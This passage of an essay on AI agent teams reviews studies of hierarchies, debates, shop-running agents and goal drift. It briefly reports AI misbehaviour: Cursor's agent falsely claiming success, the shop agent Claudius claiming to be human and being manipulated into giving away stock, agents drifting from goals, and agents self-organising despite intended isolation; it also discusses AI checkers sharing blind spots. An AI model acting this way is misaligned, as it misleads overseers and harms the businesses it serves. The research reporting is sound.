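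Each agent usually chose the next most obvious task. It claimed the task by adding a small file with the task's name to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the slower one to choose another. These files were locks too, but they worked much better than Cursor's, probably in part because Carlini's agents competed only when they chose the same task, while every agent at Cursor had to queue for one file. Carlini also used a newer model, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the locks.

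Tests provided much of the remaining coordination. Agents could use the list of failing tests as a task list and move on when a test passed. Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones, so agents left progress notes in shared files for later sessions.

The arrangement broke down when the agents reached Linux. Compiling it is one giant task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler whose output he could trust. Each agent compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the problem had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled.

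Suppose a selection of 64 files has one faulty file. The agent can find it in six rounds by switching half of the remaining files to GCC each time and trying again. With this method, different agents could look for different bugs. Like the clicks in Simon's faulty safe, GCC let agents confirm one part of the answer at a time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, like dials whose correct settings depend on each other, and finding these pairs required a further search method.

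Carlini still did much of a coordinator's job himself. He noticed when the agents were stuck, wrote new tests, and gave some agents standing roles such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to block such changes. Cursor had loosened its checks to keep hundreds of agents moving, but a team of 16 can probably keep working under stricter ones.

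Coordination through tests depends heavily on their quality. Carlini warned that unless the tests are nearly perfect, the agents will solve the wrong problem, and a bad test would mislead all 16 at once. Tests also leave things out. The code the compiler produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. The agents could not fit the code for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors within a size limit, so their compiler uses GCC for that stage. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed and compared the program to a competent textbook implementation. Most projects have no trusted program like GCC to check against, so this method would be harder to use for something new.

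### Cursor's second swarm

In July 2026 Cursor published a better test of its own progress. It had an old and a new version of its system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, using only SQLite's documentation. Both versions had the same models and amount of time, and Cursor scored them on tests the agents had not seen. Lin reports that the new version did better with every combination of models. With the model Grok 4.5, the new version passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while the old one got so far out of control that Cursor paused it before its second hour.

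The browser project had peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and the new system peaks at about 1,000 a second. Git could not handle that rate, so Cursor wrote its own version control system. Every change passes through it, so Cursor also used it to detect collisions between agents and built some coordination rules into it. Changes had also passed through the integrator, but that was a language model that had to consider each one, and ordinary software can apply a fixed rule far more quickly.

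Planners can still cause problems at this speed. Lin describes "split-brain" designs, in which two planners with no information about each other build the same thing in different ways. Each planner's workers may do their tasks perfectly, and the fault is visible only when someone looks at both halves of the project.

Expensive models can also do the planning while cheaper ones write the code. Lin found that every mix of models produced results of similar quality, at very different costs. This supports Garicano's idea that a firm saves money by keeping costly expertise for the people at the top, although here the cheaper models still need to program competently.

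The SQLite test is stronger evidence than the browser project because the old and new versions had the same models and the same amount of time, and the test measured whether the code worked. But Cursor chose a task it knew the old version had struggled with, which favoured the new one. Both versions were hierarchies, so we can't tell from the result whether a flat team, or one agent with the same budget, would have done as well.

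## Controlled comparisons of central, flat and layered agent teams

To find out whether a hierarchy works better than a flat team or a single agent, researchers have to change the organisation while keeping the models, tasks and tools the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with small teams. The revised version of their paper covers 260 configurations. Each combines a language model, one of six *benchmarks* (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and one of five organisations:

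| Organisation | How it works | Average turns per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work | 27.7 | 46.3% |
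| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some messages between subagents | 44.3 | 45.2% |

On average, the central team did no better than one agent. But the average combines some very large gains with some very large losses.

### Company accounts and Minecraft recipes

Finance Agent's tasks are the kind of work a junior financial analyst does, and PlanCraft's involve making objects in the game Minecraft. The table shows a single agent's success rate on four of the benchmarks and how much higher or lower each team's rate was.

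| Benchmark | One agent | Central team | Debating team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Records of the agents' work help explain the losses in PlanCraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A central team assigned the recipe research to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe takes a single step, and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

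A question about a company's finances is easier to divide among agents. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's announcement of the research, gives the example of agents that study revenue trends, costs and market comparisons at the same time. No agent has to wait for the others, and the orchestrator needs only their conclusions. In Simon's terms, the links between the parts are weak.

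Kim and colleagues also scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1. Finance Agent and PlanCraft scored almost the same, 0.41 and 0.42, so complexity alone cannot explain the contrast between their results. The score is a poor general guide to whether teams help. According to the paper's appendix, teams stop helping at about 0.40, yet they helped on Finance Agent, which is just above that. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that scored only 0.26, every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent.

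### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues report an overhead of 58% for independent agents, 263% for debating ones, 285% for central teams and 515% for hybrids. These percentages count extra turns, since 27.7 turns is 285% more than 7.2, although Kim and colleagues in places describe them as extra messages. Multiplying the turns by the paper's figures for messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for each of the three kinds of team that communicate. The hybrid team therefore took 60% more turns than the central one to exchange about the same number of messages.

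Extra turns are a problem when the budget is fixed, because they leave fewer tokens for each turn. Kim and colleagues gave every organisation an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which allows roughly 670 tokens per turn for a single agent, 170 for a central team and 110 for a hybrid team.

It isn't clear how closely the budgets matched. The paper also reports that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token as central teams. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the central teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure. The step limits differed too, with at most ten steps for a single agent and 45 in total for a central team's three subagents.

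Larger teams need many more turns. The paper's formula for n agents is

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. But the formula comes from smaller teams, and in their own trial of teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at a size of about eight, though this measures cost rather than the quality of the applications. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute the decline in larger teams to the work of coordinating, and not merely to agents having too much text to read. These limits don't apply directly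 to Cursor's hundreds of agents, because their total budget could grow and the workers did not talk to one another.

### A fairer opponent for the team

Some comparisons are still valid when budgets are unequal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes that a team deserves credit for beating a single agent only if the agent had at least as many resources. If the agent does as well with the same resources or fewer, the team has no advantage. By this rule, the teams' losses in PlanCraft still count even if the teams used more tokens. The gain on Finance Agent is less certain, because some of it may come from the extra tokens.

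A single agent can also use a larger budget without teamwork, by answering the same question several times and choosing its most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recalculated results from an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025). A debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for one attempt by one agent and 74.7% for a vote among five separate answers. The vote also takes less computation than the debate, because it uses the answers the five agents give before debating.

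Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of them when it was compared with repeated attempts, but remained in the other 70. Voting needs answers that can match, so it would not help much in writing a web browser, where five agents would produce five different programs.

When every agent starts with the same information, discussion cannot add any, although it may help the agents use what they have. The case for a team is stronger when each member knows something different. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested this situation, giving each agent part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question. The debating team beat an alternative that used less compute but did worse than random guessing among the four answers. Agents in such a team evidently have to share the right facts and interpret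 them correctly, which these agents failed to do.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents could match or beat teams with the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that need several linked steps. To explain this, Tran and Kiela argue that a message can never contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and may contain less, so an agent that makes perfect use of its context window gains nothing from splitting the work. Real agents use long contexts imperfectly, and they expect teams to become competitive as that problem gets worse. This is consistent with Lin's reason for separating planners from workers at Cursor, where a run could last a week.

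By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that teams use computation more efficiently than single agents if the designer chooses the best number of agents and rounds. Earlier comparisons had mostly used fixed settings, which may have been unfair to teams. But a company starting a new kind of project does not know the best settings in advance.

### When one agent already does well

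Kim and colleagues concluded that a team stops being worthwhile once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the weak model GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a central team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and 50% in a central team. This pattern is plausible because a team can improve on an agent that solves 80% of the tasks only in the remaining 20%, and it may turn some of the agent's correct answers into wrong ones.

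A formula in *PACE* describes one way this could happen. Let p be the share of agents that have the right answer. After a round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The share then changes by

(1 − p) a − p b

which is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, that threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. Nothing in the formula makes the threshold 45%, since it depends on how easily agents change their minds. (The formula also assumes that a and b don't depend on how many of the other agents are right, which seems unlikely in a real debate.)

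The evidence for the 45% figure is weaker than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results in which one term reduces the benefit of extra agents as the single agent improves. This term is statistically significant (p = 0.004) if all 260 results are treated as independent, but they come from only six benchmarks, and the term is no longer significant after correcting for this (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues still call the effect their most robust finding because a different term remains significant after the correction. But that term shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent also does well.

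Chance can also make teams appear to help weak agents and harm strong ones. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, contributed only 20 tasks each, so every score on them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Suppose an agent and a team are equally good and would each solve half of all such tasks. If the agent happens to solve 12 of its 20, the team will probably look worse, and if the agent solves only 8, the team will probably look better. Many such results plotted together will show the pattern even though the teams are no better or worse than the agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, make the general point that a gain will tend to fall as its own baseline rises, simply because of how researchers calculate it.

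These two small benchmarks also provided the main check on the 45% rule, which correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. Each case compared the single agent with the best of four teams, so the teams had four chances to score higher by luck.

The whole equation became less accurate when Kim and colleagues added the two benchmarks. The first version, with four benchmarks, explained about 51% of the variation in held-out results, while the revised version explains about 37%. The penalty for using teams on tasks with many tools shrank by more than two thirds, and the benefits of more capable models no longer appeared to accelerate.

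Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three on web research, but a central or debating team did best each time. The gains did fit the idea behind the 45% rule. GPT-5.2, which solved 45% of the tasks alone, gained 7% from its best team, while the two Gemini models solved 36% and 34% alone and gained about 40%.

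### Teams that serve customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, which Kim and colleagues had left out. A language model played the customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company in about 7,950 conversations. Either a single agent handled the request, or an orchestrator handled it with help from a database agent and a company policy adviser. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and limited how many tokens each team could produce.

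The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that met the basic checks, and tied in the other. The average difference was −28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −44 to −12. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

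Some of this was due to the team's poor design. Its orchestrator could not see the exact specifications of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change a record, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. This is a severe case of control loss. Yang and Shi had designed a remedy but did not run it in the main experiment. The result also depended on which model played the customer. With a different one, the team won by ten points in the case that had been a tie.

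The experiment is therefore good evidence against using this team, but it doesn't refute the general idea that weak agents gain more from teamwork. Yang and Shi say they could not determine whether the gain declines as agents improve. They used small or fast models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, rather than the strongest ones available in October 2026.

### What "17.2 times" means

In Google's announcement, Kim and Liu say that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central team limits this to 4.4 times. They define amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result.

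According to the revised paper, both figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on token counts in records of the agents' work. They do not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails on 53% of the tasks. The paper gives failure-rate ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the first table imply ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for central teams.

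The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Independent agents send one another nothing, and the paper records no coordination failures among them. Kim and colleagues also used a single figure for each organisation across all six benchmarks, so their equation cannot separate the effect of amplified errors from the effects of other differences between organisations.

The paper's counts of different kinds of mistake are better evidence that checking helps. Single agents left out a fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and teams of independent agents did so in 24.1%. The rate was 11.2% in debating teams and 8.3% in central ones. An orchestrator that reads three reports has a good chance of noticing what one of them omits. Central teams also contradicted themselves less often. But adding more channels of communication created new failures,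 such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 1.8% of cases in central teams and 12.4% in hybrids.

### Faulty members

In *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2024) deliberately made some agents produce faulty work and compared how several team structures performed. This tests the effect of a consistently bad agent, which an average over ordinary mistakes doesn't show. The structure that lost the least performance had one agent above two others, who could also talk to each other. This supports the idea that a supervisor can contain a bad agent's mistakes. The experiment used 2024 models, though, and newer ones may be better at spotting another agent's errors, or at producing errors that are hard to spot.

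The formula from *PACE* suggests that a persuasive faulty agent would affect a debate by raising b, the chance that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one. If b rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the threshold would fall from 75% to 50%, and discussion would harm agents that start at 60% instead of helping them.

A supervisor can also be the faulty member. Kim and colleagues tested a similar case by mixing strong and weak models in central teams for web research. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5 were right 34% of the time. Accuracy fell to 21% when the weaker GPT-5 nano was in charge of GPT-5 subagents, and to 19% when GPT-5 was in charge of GPT-5 nano subagents. With Claude models, a weak orchestrator lowered accuracy by only one point, and weak subagents lowered it by six. These results slightly favor putting the expertise in the subagents, whereas Garicano's theory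 of the firm puts it at the top. A weak subagent may fail to find a fact, and the orchestrator then cannot include it in the answer.

Most failures have no single culprit. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, identified 14 ways in which teams go wrong. Kim and colleagues, who used this taxonomy to sort their own errors, group them under three headings:

| Type of failure | A case from the teams at Cursor and Anthropic |
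|---|---|
| Specification: the instructions or roles are wrong | Cursor's agents worked extensively on rarely used browser features because the instructions asked for complete web standards |
| Misalignment between agents | Two of Anthropic's subagents both researched the same supply chains |
| Verification: nobody checks the result properly | Cursor's first agent claimed success when it was far from finished |

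The taxonomy had a reported agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The frequency of each failure has probably changed since then because models have improved. The three headings are still useful because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. For example, a better model may follow a bad instruction more faithfully, which would make the first kind of failure worse.

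### One factory under four sets of rules

The experiments so far compare teams on largely unrelated tasks, but in a factory, one agent's use of a machine delays every other agent that needs it. In *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated factory called DESBench to compare the parcel company's four options for placing authority, changing only the rules about who decides. The factory has five areas divided into twelve work cells. Jobs arrive, machines break down, and all the cells share limits on resources such as energy.

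Cells must accept assigned work under the centralised and hierarchical rules, but may refuse it under the heterarchical and holonic ones. A mediator manages the bidding among heterarchical cells. A holonic area offers refused work to its other cells before returning it to the plant.

These are the averages over 30 runs for one model, GPT-5.4, in one of the two software frameworks that Wang and colleagues tried:

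| | Centralised | Hierarchical | Heterarchical | Holonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| Total lateness of completed jobs | 255.6 | 156.9 | 154.0 | 30.7 |
| Violations of shared limits | 32.4 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 5.3 |
| Messages | 118.0 | 115.1 | 471.2 | 90.3 |
| Makespan | 78.2 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 25.9 |
| Runs that ended early | 3% | 13% | 0% | 93% |

The holonic team scores best on lateness, violations, messages and makespan, but its lateness and makespan scores are misleading. *Makespan* normally means the time a factory needs to finish all its jobs. DESBench instead records when a run ended, whatever the reason, and most holonic runs ended early with about seven of the ten jobs unfinished. Dividing makespan by the number of completed jobs gives 9.3 units of time per job for the holonic team and 6.4 for the heterarchical one, making the holonic team the slowest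 of the four. The lateness total also leaves out jobs that the team never finished. Wang and colleagues warn about this.

The other three teams finished nearly everything. The heterarchical team completed all ten jobs in every run, but it needed four times as many messages as the hierarchical team for a gain of less than one job. The centralised team was the slowest of the three, although Leitão and Restivo expect a single decision-maker that sees everything to be the best at optimisation. A language model that can see the whole factory still has to calculate a good schedule, which is hard.

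The centralised team broke the shared limits less often than the other two, but its violations were larger. Its total energy use above the limit was 14,472 units, close to the hierarchical team's 15,293 and well above the heterarchical team's 10,541. Its advantage therefore depends on whether the factory's owner cares more about the number of violations or the amount of excess energy.

The choice of model affected the holonic team far more than the centralised team. The holonic team completed 2.8 jobs with GPT-5.4, 9.0 with Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 with Qwen 3.5, while the centralised team completed 9.8, 10.0 and 9.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that holonic teams respect the limits because cells that make their own decisions act cautiously. That may be true of GPT-5.4, but the holonic team with Gemini committed 51.0 violations, nearly as many as the hierarchical team with the same model. Low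 output also makes violations less likely, because a factory that has stopped working uses little energy. Holonic rules let each cell refuse work, so the results depend heavily on how willing the model is to accept it.

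## An AI shopkeeper with an AI manager

An AI agent that rarely refuses requests can keep a factory busy but may give away a shop's stock. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, found products, set prices and served Anthropic staff. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

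Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with two more agents. Seymour Cash became Claudius's manager, and Clothius took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, built the hardware and software behind the shop.

### What the manager saw and decided

Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents, where the two also discussed strategy. A diagram in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* shows that Cash could also exchange messages with Clothius and human staff. Anthropic does not mention Cash having separate access to the sales records, so it probably relied mostly on what others told it.

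In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on taking in $408.75, about twice the target, and set a goal of $15,000 for the quarter. Cash put sales so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, but the gap was actually about $64 larger. It also required its approval for every financial decision and banned prices with a margin below 50%. If the margin is a share of the price, an item that cost $5 had to sell for at least $10.

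Only humans could pay suppliers, so Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it.

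Anthropic published these changes without the sums of money involved, so the total effect could have gone either way. Here are two invented shops to which the same changes happen:

| Given away per week | Shop A before | Shop A after | Shop B before | Shop B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $100 | $20 | $100 | $20 |
| Free items | $40 | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| Refunds | $10 | $30 | $50 | $150 |
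| Store credits | $10 | $20 | $50 | $100 |
| Total | $160 | $90 | $240 | $290 |

Shop A saves $70 a week, while shop B gives away $50 more than before. This is the kind of problem Holmström and Milgrom studied, since pressure to cut discounts does not stop an agent from pleasing customers in some other way.

Claudius may have stopped requesting the most generous deals once it needed permission, so the high approval rate does not prove that Cash had poor judgement. But Cash seems to have learned about many cases only from the subordinate seeking approval, so it was in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

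Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents, Claudius and Cash, had been chatting all night, drifting from business to "eternal transcendence". More forceful prompts eventually stopped this.

According to The Decoder, the shop made sharp weekly losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. But Anthropic had also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, rewritten the instructions, added tools and installed machines in New York and London. By then, staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Nobody ran the same shop without Cash for comparison, and Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of its manager.

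Less friendly customers could still ruin the business. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock.

### Why procedures helped more than pressure

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius immediately answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its prompts made it check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but customers got realistic answers. The inventory system also began showing Claudius what it had paid for each item.

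A target such as "Make no sales at a loss" gives an agent a reason to avoid losses, but Claudius also needed to know what an item cost to tell whether a sale would lose money. A procedure has the agent check the cost when it decides on a sale, without waiting for the manager to notice a problem. Anthropic compares procedures to an institution's memory because a checklist can keep employees from repeating others' mistakes.

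Clothius was also a more successful addition than Cash. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation of roles, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. In Simon's terms, the two jobs are only weakly linked, since the design of a T-shirt hardly affects the price of a fizzy drink. The Decoder reports margins above 40% on stress balls but a loss of about 50% on branded hats. Tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, an improvement that came from equipment rather than organisation.

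These are the judgements of the company that ran the shop. The procedures, tools and new agents were introduced during the same months, so their separate effects are as hard to measure as the manager's.

### Two agents with the same weakness

An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Cash objected, and Cash proposed 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

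Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which is unsurprising because both ran on the same model. A *common-mode failure* occurs when an agent and its checker both fail because they share a weakness.

Suppose a shopkeeper faces 1,000 possible errors and misses 20% of them, or 200. If its manager also misses 20%, independently of what the shopkeeper misses, 40 errors get past both, or 4% of the 1,000. But if the manager misses 80% of the errors the shopkeeper missed, 160 get past both, or 16%.

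| | Missed by the manager, out of the 200 the shopkeeper missed | Missed by the manager, out of the 800 the shopkeeper caught | Manager's total misses | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent manager | 40 | 160 | 200 | 4% |
| Manager with the same weakness | 160 | 40 | 200 | 16% |

Each manager misses 200 of 1,000 errors when tested alone, so they would look equally good on an ordinary test. To tell them apart, a designer has to test each manager on errors that the shopkeeper missed.

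Extra layers of the same kind do not help much either. With a third independent checker, only 0.8% of the errors would get through, but if the third checker also missed 80% of the errors that reached it, 12.8% would.

### Would a different model help?

An obvious remedy is to run the manager on a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much independence this might provide. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard.

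When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

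Using models from different companies seems to make their errors only slightly less alike. After controlling for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about two percentage points more often on Helm, and about seven points more often on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. A designer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less independence than expected.

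Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so random guessing is a low baseline. If the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share a mistake, and these questions make up a larger share of a more accurate model's errors. The 60% also cannot replace the 80% in the shop example, because it covers only cases where both models were wrong.

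In another experiment, closer to Cash's job, Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models better than themselves, so a weak manager might reject good work as well as approve bad work.

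They then simulated 20 firms that each interview their top-ranked quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some applicants probably deserved to fail everywhere, but the result shows that the opinions of 20 separate reviewers can be far from independent.

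A different model is still probably a better checker than a copy of the worker, and a checker with different information may be even better. The onion contract failed because somebody knew the law. A simple program that blocks any sale below cost would catch one of Claudius's most common mistakes, no matter how persuasive the customer was.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

Cash and Claudius could also fail together by gradually shifting from profit to some other goal. In the first phase, Anthropic gave Claudius tools for keeping notes because the full history of the shop would have been too long for its context window. An agent in that position has to keep pursuing its goal without seeing most of its history.

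Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal drift with a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It could not do both with the shares available. They then gave the agent news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but never directly ordered it to change. If an agent spent 80% of its budget on shares that suited its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

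When the instructions just said that the goal was profit, the four models had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and told it to ignore emissions.

Temporary goals were harder to handle. In another version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily as a means of cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to the original goal even after 64. All the models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. They were also worse at selling shares left over from the temporary goal than at choosing the right new ones. A manager that tells a shopkeeper to sell 100 items this week sets the same kind of temporary goal, and somebody has to notice when it no longer helps the business.

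To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long, meaningless message. The agents drifted much less in nearly every case, so text length was not the main cause. The researchers then restored the phase but replaced the agents' own replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of these replies. Agents apparently tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in their own record. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

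### Taking over from another agent

If an agent copies its own past behaviour, it may also copy that of the agent it replaces. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the newer models kept to the profit goal over 30 steps of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations.

In the next test, the older GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from the goal, and then a newer model took over with the full record in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when working alone, now followed GPT-4o mini away from the goal. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test with a temporary goal, many agents put new money into the right shares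 but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

This drift differs from Williamson's control loss because the new agent had the full original instruction. Most of the models that failed in the longer test could still identify the correct goal. Being good at following instructions in general did not reliably prevent drift. Qwen3-235B ranked third, behind the two GPT-5 models, in a test of whether agents put their main instructions above a conflicting message, but it drifted in several other experiments.

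Menon and colleagues also changed the main instruction halfway through a run without announcing it. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A coordinator that updates a worker's setting without announcing it therefore can't assume the worker will act on the change.

Omitting one detail can weaken an instruction. Menon and colleagues' full prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including the shares they already held. GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal with this prompt, but did not do so perfectly when the requirement was left out. Some apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague order. A manager that shortens an order for its workers could easily drop such a detail. Even a complete order may not be enough, as the database agent in Yang and Shi's customer-service team showed.

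Designers therefore face a tradeoff at every handover. A full record preserves the details but also passes on the previous agent's bad habits, while a short summary removes many of those habits but may lose important details. Even after Cursor's fresh starts, drift remained in the code, just as the unsold shares had remained.

Agents can also coordinate without a planned handover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a large group of agents had organised themselves without an appointed coordinator, even though they were meant to be isolated from one another.

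### Shops with human workers

In 2026 Andon Labs began putting AI managers in charge of people. An agent named Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop that opened in April. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

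Luna was told to make a profit but has not made one. In May it estimated monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a shortfall of $6,300 to $8,300. Slashdot, citing a visit by the news site SFGate, reports that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September. That is a drop of about $8,000 a month since the opening, so Luna's estimate seems to have been fairly accurate.

Luna also lost track of one of its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This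 resembles the drift through inaction in the investment experiments, but the cause may have been simpler, in that Luna no longer had the policy in view.

Human workers can catch some of an AI manager's mistakes that another copy of the model would miss, because they make different mistakes themselves. At a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened in spring 2026, an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on an order of 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

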